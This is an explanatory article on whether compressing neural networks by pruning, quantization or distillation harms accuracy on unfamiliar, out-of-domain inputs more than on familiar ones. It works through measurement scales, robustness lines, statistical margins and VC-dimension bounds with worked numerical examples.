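# Does compressing a neural network hurt unfamiliar inputs more than familiar ones?

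## What compression does and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 61 million weights, and large language models have billions. Storing the weights takes memory, and fetching them takes energy. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) report that reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.9. Model compression makes a network smaller while keeping its behaviour close to the original's. The main techniques are pruning, which deletes weights; quantization, which stores them less precisely; and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

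Engineers usually accept a compressed network once its accuracy on a test set holds up. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) criticised researchers for describing the costs of compression almost entirely through overall accuracy. Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, still found that benchmarks mostly score compressed models on data like the training data. In-domain data comes from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-domain data comes from a different source. A distribution shift is any difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use.

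Networks in use often receive shifted data, and compression can lower their accuracy on it even when their accuracy on familiar data holds up. *Toward domain generalized pruning by scoring out-of-distribution importance* (2022) compared image classifiers before and after pruning and found that some looked "lossless" on the familiar image style but did much worse on other styles. *Recti-Q* (2026) points out that in a robot, such errors can pass from the vision network into motion planning. The question is whether compression reduces accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and whether the difference grows as the network shrinks.

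### Pruning

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviews 81 papers, and nearly every method in them follows the same procedure. It trains the network fully, gives each weight or group of weights a score, deletes those with the lowest scores, and trains the network again so that the remaining weights can compensate. Many methods repeat the steps after the initial training several times. Pruning turns a network f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W′ holds the retrained weights. The original f(x; W) is called the dense parent, and the share of weights that the mask sets to zero is the sparsity.

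The simplest score is a weight's absolute size. Han and colleagues deleted small weights from AlexNet and cut it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, went from 42.78% to 42.77%. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the weights before accuracy fell. Repeated rounds of pruning and retraining raised that to about eight ninths. Retraining normally uses the original training data, so it repairs damage that shows up on that data, and the procedure doesn't check any other kind of input.

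Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights. This leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrix, which ordinary hardware multiplies no faster than before. Structured pruning removes whole units instead. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) pruned convolutional networks, which are image models built from small pattern detectors called filters. They ranked the filters in a layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, then removed the lowest-ranked filters and the parts of the next layer that read their output. They copied the remaining weights into a new, smaller network and retrained it.

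Li and colleagues removed 64% of the weights and 34% of the arithmetic from VGG-16, an image classifier, and its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. This small improvement means little because they reported the best test result reached during retraining. Removing 10.8% of the weights from ResNet-34 raised its error on ImageNet from 26.77% to 27.83%.

### Quantization

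Quantization keeps the weights but rounds each one to a coarse grid, so that a weight which took 32 bits takes 8 or 4. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, described the scheme in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones. An integer q stands for the real number

r = S(q − Z).

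The scale S is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero-point Z is the integer that stands for exactly 0. With b bits there are 2^b grid points, so if the values in a layer run from min to max, S = (max − min)/(2^b − 1). *iRNN* (2021) gives the formula for converting a real value r to an integer q, which is q = round(r/S) + Z, with Z = round(−min/S).

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1.00 to 1.55, and one of them is 0.434. At 8 bits there are 256 grid points, so the scale S is 2.55/255 = 0.01 and the zero point Z is 100. The weight becomes round(43.4) + 100 = 143, which decodes to 0.43, an error of 0.004. At 4 bits there are 16 grid points, so S is 2.55/15 = 0.17 and Z is 6. The weight becomes round(2.55) + 6 = 9, which decodes to 0.51, an error of 0.076, or nearly a fifth of the weight.

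Post-training quantization applies this rounding to a trained network. Jacob and colleagues found that it works well for large networks and badly for small ones, and they named two common causes of the poor results. The first is outlier weights. In the layer above, a single weight of 24.5 would increase the 8-bit step from 0.01 to 0.1 for all the other weights. The second is that output channels in the same layer share one grid even when their ranges differ greatly, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

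Their remedy, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding whenever the network computes an output during training, but keeps the underlying weights in full precision so that small corrections can accumulate. The network then learns weights that still work after rounding.

Many schemes also round the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes from each input. The range of these values depends on the data. Jacob and colleagues tracked this range during training and clamped any value outside it to the nearest end. An unfamiliar input that produces larger activations than the training data did will therefore lose information, which is one reason to suspect that quantization might hurt unfamiliar inputs more.

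### Distillation

Distillation trains a new, small network (the student) to reproduce a large network's (the teacher's) answers on the training examples, including the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image of a BMW, which has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A plain label ("BMW") doesn't include that information.

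The trouble is that a good teacher's wrong-answer probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities by

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where the temperature T is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the ranking of the mistakes becomes something a student can learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature, usually with a smaller extra term for the correct labels, and goes back to T = 1 in use.

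On the MNIST handwritten digits, a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 test errors. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the plain labels without regularisation (measures that discourage memorising), and 74 when trained to match the teacher at T = 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, but only 14 after they raised its built-in preference for answering "3". A student can evidently learn from its teacher how to handle some inputs missing from its own training data. However, the teacher had trained on 3s, and the researchers chose the correction using the test set, so the result does not show what happens on data unfamiliar to both networks.

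### The compression ratio

The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. Removing 90% of the weights gives a ratio of 10, and storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 gives a ratio of 4.

Unstructured pruning shrinks the stored file by less than it reduces the number of weights, because the file must also record the positions of the remaining weights. Han and colleagues put this overhead at 15.6%, or 5 extra bits per 32-bit weight, which lowers a compression ratio of 10 to about 8.6. Positions take up a larger share of the file when the weights are stored in fewer bits. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) combined pruning and quantization on AlexNet, leaving an average of 5.4 bits for each remaining weight and another 4 for its position. The compression ratio was 27 with positions included, and 35 after a final lossless coding step.

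Papers define "compression ratio" differently. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that when 10% of the weights are kept, some authors report a ratio of 10 and others report 10%. Corti and colleagues use the term for the share of channels removed from each layer. Their highest setting for ViT-Base, an image model, is 0.7, but this removes only 45.8% of the weights because only one part of each block is pruned. By the first definition, that is a ratio of about 1.8.

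### Calibration data

Retraining a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so most compression methods for such models skip it. They run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the trained network and use the resulting activations to choose which weights to delete or how to set the scales. Some methods, such as pruning by absolute size, use only the weights and need no calibration data.

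Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* that a sample of only 128 to 256 sequences can help decide which half of a model's weights survive pruning. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, a method that uses the sample to estimate how sensitive each layer is to changes in its weights. With ordinary web text as the sample, the pruned model kept 84% of the original model's score on commonsense questions and 0.4% of its score on programming tasks. With a sample drawn equally from general text, commonsense, code and mathematics, it kept 85% of the commonsense score and 52% of the programming score.

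The dense parent could program, so programming was unfamiliar only relative to the calibration sample. A compressed network can thus fail on an input because the input differs from the training data or from the few sequences that guided the compression. Separating these causes requires varying the calibration sample.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, a model made of many sub-networks ("experts") of which only a few run on each input. Calibrating on English alone kept performance strong across seven languages, and adding data beyond a small sample helped little. By contrast, *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two image-and-text models became markedly weak at reading charts after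 losing half their experts. The calibration set held mostly natural photographs, so the experts that handle charts rarely ran and scored as unimportant. A possible explanation for all of these results is that the calibration sample has to activate the parts of the network that the task needs. English text may activate much of what other languages need, while photographs do not activate enough of what charts need.

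### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Researchers have tested compressed networks on several sorts of unfamiliar data, and a result on one sort need not carry over to the next.

- Corrupted images. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, takes ordinary ImageNet test photographs and adds noise, blur, fog and the like, 15 types at five severities. The objects and the labels stay the same, and an experimenter can turn the shift up or down.
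- A new image source. The network trains on one collection and faces the same categories in another. Office-31 has three such collections, and *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) trained on each in turn and tested on the others. PACS has four styles: art, cartoon, photo and sketch.
- A new text domain or language, such as code for a model calibrated on web pages, or a language other than English.
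- Rare facts and rare cases. These often come from the same source as the training data and are then, strictly, in-domain. They are unfamiliar because training contained so few of them.
- Harder variants of a task. Language models often learn shortcuts, such as treating a negation word as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, used test sets on which such shortcuts stop working.

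Adversarial attacks are a separate subject, since an attacker builds those inputs to defeat a particular model.

*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that, across twelve public language models, pruning and quantization damage capabilities unevenly and "in no fixed order".

### Two different gaps

In machine learning, generalisation usually means accurate predictions on new data from the same distribution as the training data, as it does in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026). The generalisation gap is the error on new in-domain data minus the error on the training data. It measures how much of a network's success on its training examples came from memorising them. The out-of-domain gap is the error on out-of-domain data minus the error on new in-domain data. It measures how much the error rises when the data come from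 a different source.

The two can move in opposite directions. Consider a dense parent and its compressed version with these invented error rates:

| | Dense parent | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1% | 4% |
| New in-domain data | 6% | 7% |
| Out-of-domain data | 20% | 25% |
| Generalisation gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Out-of-domain gap | 14 points | 18 points |

The smaller network memorises less, so its generalisation gap shrinks. Its in-domain error rises by one point, which most engineers would accept, but its out-of-domain gap grows by four. A theorem that uses a network's capacity (roughly, how many different input-output patterns networks of its kind can fit) to limit the generalisation gap could be correct about both networks and still put no limit on the last row.

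The out-of-domain gap can also be negative, when the new source is easier than the old one. The dense parent nearly always has a gap too, so a large gap in a compressed network is not by itself evidence against compression. Such evidence requires comparing the two networks, and the result can depend on the scale used to measure the harm.

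## How to tell whether unfamiliar inputs are hurt more

In an invented but ordinary case, a dense parent errs on 5% of in-domain inputs and 30% of out-of-domain inputs, and its compressed version errs on 8% and 36%. Compression made the network worse on both. Which inputs it hurt more depends on the arithmetic:

| Scale | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 3 | 6 | Unfamiliar |
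| Share of accuracy retained | 96.8% | 91.4% | Unfamiliar |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.6 | 1.2 | Familiar |
| Rise in the log-odds of an error | 0.50 | 0.27 | Familiar |
| Fall in probit accuracy | 0.24 | 0.17 | Familiar |

When accuracy falls from 95% to 92% on familiar inputs and from 70% to 64% on unfamiliar ones, the network keeps 92/95 of its accuracy on familiar inputs and 64/70 on unfamiliar ones. Its error rate is multiplied by 8/5 on familiar inputs and by 36/30 on unfamiliar ones. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the accuracy. On familiar inputs they rise from 5/95 to 8/92, which raises their natural logarithm by 0.50. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal (bell-shaped) curve that has that share of the area to its left. On familiar inputs it falls by 0.24, from 1.645 to 1.405.

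Epidemiologists have the same problem when two causes of a disease act together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from lung cancer data. Among people not exposed to asbestos, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers. Among people exposed to it, the risk was 0.67% for non-smokers and 4.5% for smokers. Smoking added 0.84 percentage points of risk without asbestos and 3.83 with it, but it multiplied the risk by 8.6 without asbestos and 6.7 with it.

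If two causes both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. Distribution shift and compression usually both raise the error rate, so we learn very little from finding an interaction on one scale or another. The choice of scale has to depend on the purpose of the comparison.

### Which scale for which purpose

Points lost is the right scale when all mistakes are about equally bad. In the invented case, compression causes 60 extra mistakes per 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and 30 per 1,000 familiar ones. If a server has time to run the dense parent on only 1,000 inputs a day, it should run it on the unfamiliar ones. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a drug with 100 doses, and they show that choosing by risk ratio can favor the wrong group of patients.

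The share of accuracy retained is useful for comparing tasks with very different scores. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* used it, dividing a pruned network's accuracy on each corruption by the dense parent's accuracy on the same corruption. But this measure is biased towards finding extra harm on unfamiliar inputs. A 3-point loss on both kinds of input leaves 96.8% of the familiar accuracy and 95.7% of the unfamiliar accuracy, because the unfamiliar accuracy started lower. The measure also doesn't account for guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a network that fell from 70% accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, would still retain 71% of its accuracy.

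The ratio of error rates is useful when a system was built to handle the number of mistakes the parent network makes. If a team of people corrects the errors on familiar inputs, for example, its workload grows by 60%. The ratio can be misleading when error rates are tiny, because an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the errors but adds only two per thousand inputs.

Log-odds and probits stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a move from 85% to 95% counts for more than a move from 55% to 65%. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a statistics paper, warns that an interaction can appear or vanish when an analyst switches between probabilities and probits. These scales are useful for asking whether compression did something particular to unfamiliar inputs or just made the network weaker.

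*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model of what "just weaker" would look like. Every network has a skill s, every image has a difficulty t, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ converts a probit back into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

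Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)),

and its probit is a straight-line function of its skill. An unfamiliar test set has harder images, so its μ is larger.

If compression only lowers s, and σ is the same for both test sets, the probit falls by the same amount on both. In the invented case, a fall of 0.24 would lower accuracy on unfamiliar images from 70% to 61.2%, a loss of almost nine points, compared with three on familiar images. The compressed network actually scored 64% on unfamiliar images. It lost twice as many points there as on familiar images, but fewer than a uniform loss of skill would predict.

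### Excess error and prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, set out two measures for this question. The excess loss of a network with weights θ, trained on data from distribution D and tested on data from D′, is

e(θ, D′) = E_D′[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))] − E_D[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))],

where E is an average over new inputs x with correct answers y, and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, e is simply the out-of-domain gap. They compute it for the dense parent (e) and for the pruned network (ê), and the excess-error difference is ê − e. In the invented case the gaps are 25 and 28 points, so the difference is 3.

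Rearranging the terms gives 6 points lost on unfamiliar inputs minus 3 points lost on familiar ones, which is again 3. This is the additive interaction that VanderWeele and Knol describe, so the excess-error difference has the strengths and weaknesses of comparing losses in points. A difference of zero means that the accuracy lost on the ordinary test set is a good guide to the accuracy lost elsewhere.

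The prune potential asks how far one can prune before the damage shows. It is the highest sparsity at which

E_D[ℓ(pruned network) − ℓ(dense parent)] ≤ δ,

with a margin δ of 0.5 percentage points of error. In practice the candidates are the networks that come out of repeated pruning and retraining. A network may have a prune potential of 90% on familiar data and 50% on unfamiliar data, in which case an engineer who pruned 90% of the weights on the strength of the ordinary test would have gone too far. Liebenwein and colleagues often found such a drop on corrupted images, and their trends held up under other margins.

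However, a fixed margin in percentage points is stricter on hard data. A drop of half a point is 0.047 probits at 95% accuracy and 0.014 at 70%. A network that lost the same number of probits on familiar data and on harder, unfamiliar data would reach the margin on the unfamiliar data first, so its prune potential there would be lower. Prune potential is more useful for deciding how much of a network can be removed before the loss is noticeable than for explaining what caused the loss.

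### Accuracy on the line

It's better to measure how far out-of-domain accuracy should fall than to fix it in advance, as the uniform-skill model does. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large convolutional networks, and plotted each one's out-of-domain accuracy against its in-domain accuracy, both in probits. The points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.5% of the variance across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar images, and 98.4% across 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years.

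Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

They give a partial explanation from a toy problem. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds of spread σ, centred on μ and −μ, and a linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). The shift changes the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread to γσ. Substituting gives

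new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + βθ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and the relationship is nearly a line of slope α/γ. This argument requires θ to be independent of Δ. Pruning a linear classifier using only the training data keeps θ independent of Δ, so in this toy problem pruning can only move a classifier along the line.

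Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already turned the line into a measure. Let β(x) be the out-of-domain accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-domain accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

its height above the line in points of accuracy. They wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. A model that scores 80% in-domain and 75% out-of-domain has a smaller gap than one that scores 90% and 76%, but the second is more accurate on both test sets, and comparing gaps or raw scores alone settles nothing.

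For the invented compressed network, the verdict depends on the slope of the line. Each row below assumes a line that passes through the dense parent, at 95% and 70%:

| Slope | Predicted out-of-domain accuracy at 92% in-domain | Effective robustness of the compressed network (actual accuracy 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.2% | +2.8 points |
| 0.7 | 63.9% | +0.1 points |
| 0.4 | 66.6% | −2.6 points |

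At a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation of their toy problem, the compressed network is at a lower point on the same line. It makes six more mistakes per hundred unfamiliar inputs, which a user will notice, but an uncompressed network with 92% in-domain accuracy would make as many. Compression lowered the network's accuracy without making it less robust than other networks with that accuracy. It causes an extra loss, beyond what in-domain accuracy accounts for, only at the shallowest slope. A study can't estimate the slope from two networks, so it has to test many others before it can claim an extra loss.

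A bad network can also have high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore paired this measure with relative robustness, which is a modified model's out-of-domain accuracy minus that of the original model. In one test on video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. The compressed network's relative robustness is −6 points whichever line is used.

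### Where the line fails

The straightness of the probit line may be partly luck. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two joined straight segments to untransformed accuracies and got almost as good a fit as the probit line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays curved even on probit axes when the data contain spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in one data source and fail in another.

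Under some shifts, no usable line relates in-domain accuracy to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new slides. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where the line explained 44% of the variance. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93%, which agrees with their theory.

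In other cases, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs falls as accuracy on familiar ones rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks for the tissue-slide task, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within a single network, longer retraining usually went with slightly higher in-domain accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks at one fixed training length, which is roughly what earlier studies had done. Pruning normally includes retraining, so some of the harm to unfamiliar inputs could come from the extra training rather than the missing weights.

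Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that label noise combined with irrelevant features is enough to turn the correlation negative. In its coloured-digit experiment, the correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can hide failures on some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched out-of-domain test sets for subsets on which better in-domain models do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. They selected the subset to make the correlation as low as possible, but tested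 it on models they had not used in the selection. In a sketch dataset, the same search found a subset of only about 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most benchmarks show a linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy because they contain no shift that makes relying on shortcuts lower accuracy. A compressed network can therefore fall on the line of such a benchmark and still rely more heavily on shortcuts than the original network.

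Pruned networks follow the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy on some shifts but not others. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned three kinds of image classifier to between 50% and 95% sparsity. In-domain accuracy often strongly predicted out-of-domain accuracy whatever the pruning method, but not for pixelated images or two types of noise. Methods that pick out a subnetwork before any ordinary training gave some protection against noise, and in those cases the correlation could be negative. Where there is no line, effective robustness has no baseline, so only the error rates themselves can be compared.

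### Dense parent or same-size control

Comparing the compressed network with its dense parent measures the accuracy lost by replacing the parent. Comparing it with a small network of the same size, trained directly, shows whether compression is a better way to get a small network. Suppose this same-size control gets 10% of in-domain inputs and 41% of out-of-domain inputs wrong. The compressed network has lower error on both, at 8% and 36%. Its excess-error difference is +3 points against the parent and −3 against the control. Compression is the better choice if the device can't hold the parent, but there is reason to keep the parent if it fits.

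The control also helps to identify the cause. If it shows the same extra loss on unfamiliar inputs, small size is enough to explain the loss. If only the compressed network shows it, the deletion, rounding or retraining is more likely the cause. Existing evidence suggests that size alone does little beyond its effect on accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, found smaller accuracy drops in larger models, but in-domain accuracy, not the number of parameters, explained the advantage.

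The right control depends on the compression method. For distillation, the control is the student architecture trained on plain labels, as in the digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues. Quantization leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the control should match the compressed network's size in memory instead. For an 8-bit network, that would be a 32-bit network with a quarter as many weights. For pruning, the findings of Teney and colleagues suggest adding a dense parent network that gets the same extra training as the pruned one. Liebenwein and colleagues also included a separately trained dense network, which shows how much two uncompressed networks differ by chance.

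### Test images and training runs

The excess-error difference combines four error rates, each with sampling error. An error rate p measured on n independent inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the invented case used four separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the difference of 3 points would have a 95% margin of about ±4.6 points. Testing both networks on the same inputs reduces the margin, because only the inputs on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on 5% of familiar and 12% of unfamiliar inputs, the margin falls to ±2.5 points, so the interval barely excludes zero.

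VanderWeele and Knol note that detecting interactions generally takes fairly large samples, and out-of-domain test sets are often small. For example, two of the video sets that Taori and colleagues used had 1,109 and 2,530 images. Small test sets make prune potential especially unreliable, because its half-point margin is five images out of 1,000.

Adding test images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Training with the same recipe but a different random seed can give the same in-domain accuracy and a very different out-of-domain accuracy, as Teney and colleagues saw on the tissue slides. Testing a compression method therefore requires several dense parents, each compressed separately. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and their results varied more as they pruned further. With three runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the 95%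 margin on the average is about ±5 points, which is wider than the effect in the invented case.

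## Capacity bounds: what VC dimension says about smaller networks

Measuring the extra loss on unfamiliar inputs takes several dense parents, large test sets and many other networks for comparison. Predicting the loss from a network's size would be much less work. Theorems in learning theory bound a classifier's error in terms of its capacity, and they have inspired two opposite arguments, one that a small network is less likely to go wrong on new data and the other that it can't hold everything its larger original learned.

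The theorems treat an architecture as a class, the set of all classifiers its weights can produce. Pruning forces some weights to be zero, so the pruned architecture's class is a subset of the original dense network's class. Rounding also shrinks the class because each weight can take fewer values.

### VC dimension

VC dimension is the standard measure of the capacity of a class of classifiers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it in 1971 for classifiers that answer yes or no. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) defines it as the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if it contains a classifier for every possible way of dividing the points into yes and no.

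Classifiers that label one side of a straight line in the plane yes and the other side no have VC dimension 3. They can produce all 2³ = 8 labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. They can't do this for three points in a row, but the definition requires only one set that works. With four points, lines always miss at least two of the 16 labellings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

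A class that can produce every labelling of the training data will fit that data whether or not there is a pattern in it, so a good fit is no evidence that the classifier will work on new data. If the VC dimension d is much smaller than the number of training examples n, the class can produce only a small share of the 2^n labellings. The number it can produce is at most

N(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

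where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For lines and four points, this gives 15, and the true maximum is 14. For lines and 100 points it gives 166,751, out of about 10³⁰ labellings. A line that fits 100 examples has almost certainly found a real pattern.

### The bound for familiar inputs

The uniform-convergence bound turns this reasoning into a limit on error. In the form that Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning*, give it, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples:

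error on new in-domain data ≤ error on training data + √(2 ln N(n, d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

"Uniform" means that the inequality holds for every classifier in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. The last term is tiny for large data sets. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, it is about half a percentage point. The middle term contains the capacity and limits the generalisation gap.

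Applying the bound to neural networks requires their VC dimension. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) proved that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W · L · log W. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least a smaller constant times W · L · log(W/L). Up to a logarithmic factor, then, capacity grows with the number of weights times the depth.

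Partovi Nia and colleagues worked this out for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 50,000 of the MNIST digits. The network has about 267,000 weights, and its VC dimension comes to around 4.4 million. The bound on new images is then the training error plus 1.185. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. (It is also a bound for yes-or-no questions, while MNIST has ten digits.)

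The middle term responds to capacity only when the VC dimension is well below the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, the formula gives these values:

| VC dimension | Limit on the generalisation gap (middle term) |
|---|---|
| 4.4 million | 1.18 |
| 50,000 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.10 |

Once d reaches n, N(n, d) equals 2^n and the term is at its maximum of √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. If an engineer prunes 99% of the weights but keeps all the layers, scaling the original VC dimension of 4.4 million by W log W gives about 28,000, and the term is still about 1.18. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, the VC dimension would have to fall to 30.

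A simpler counting argument gives the same result for quantization. Shattering k points takes at least 2^k different classifiers. If each of the 267,000 weights has 8 bits, the class has at most 2^(8 × 267,000) members, so its VC dimension is at most about 2.1 million. With one bit per weight, the most extreme case, the limit is 267,000, still about five times the number of images. The uniform-convergence bound therefore can't be used to distinguish this network from any ordinary compressed version of it, even on familiar inputs.

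### The bound for unfamiliar inputs

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound for test data from a different source. For any classifier h in a class H,

out-of-domain error of h ≤ in-domain error of h + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in H can differ between in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in H. The term λ is the lowest joint error, in-domain plus out-of-domain, that any single classifier in H achieves.

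The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong on an input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The out-of-domain error of h is therefore at most the out-of-domain error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on out-of-domain inputs.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on in-domain inputs plus ½ d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
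3. If h and h* disagree on an in-domain input, at least one of them is wrong. Their in-domain disagreement is therefore at most the sum of their in-domain errors.

Adding these up gives the in-domain error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Replacing H with a smaller class inside it can't increase the divergence, because the divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers and fewer pairs remain. It also can't reduce the joint error λ, which is a minimum over classifiers. The in-domain error of the compressed network usually rises a little but can move either way, so the sum of the three terms can go up or down.

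A small invented example shows both outcomes. A classifier must tell cows from camels in photographs, using either the animal's shape or the background. Shape gives the right answer 95% of the time everywhere. The background rule, which answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right 95% of the time in the training source but 50% of the time in a new source where both animals appear on both surfaces. If the two cues go wrong independently, they disagree on 9.5% of the in-domain photographs and 50% of the out-of-domain ones, so half the divergence is 40.5 points.

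| Class | VC dimension | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound on out-of-domain error | Actual out-of-domain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1 | 40.5 | 10 | 55.5% | 5% (shape) or 50% |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15% | 5% |
| Background only | 0 | 0 | 55 | 60% | 50% |

Shrinking the class to the shape classifier lowers the bound from 55.5% to 15%, while shrinking it to the background classifier raises the bound to 60%. Both small classes have the same VC dimension and the same 5% in-domain error, but the background classifier is wrong ten times as often as the shape classifier on the new source. Out-of-domain error depends on which classifiers remain, and VC dimension reflects only how many remain and how varied they are.

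The bound is no more useful for the excess-error difference. Swapping the two data sources in the proof shows that each network's out-of-domain gap is at most ½ d_HΔH + λ in absolute value. If this limit were 20 points for the parent and 15 points for the compressed network, the excess-error difference could be anywhere from −35 to +35 points.

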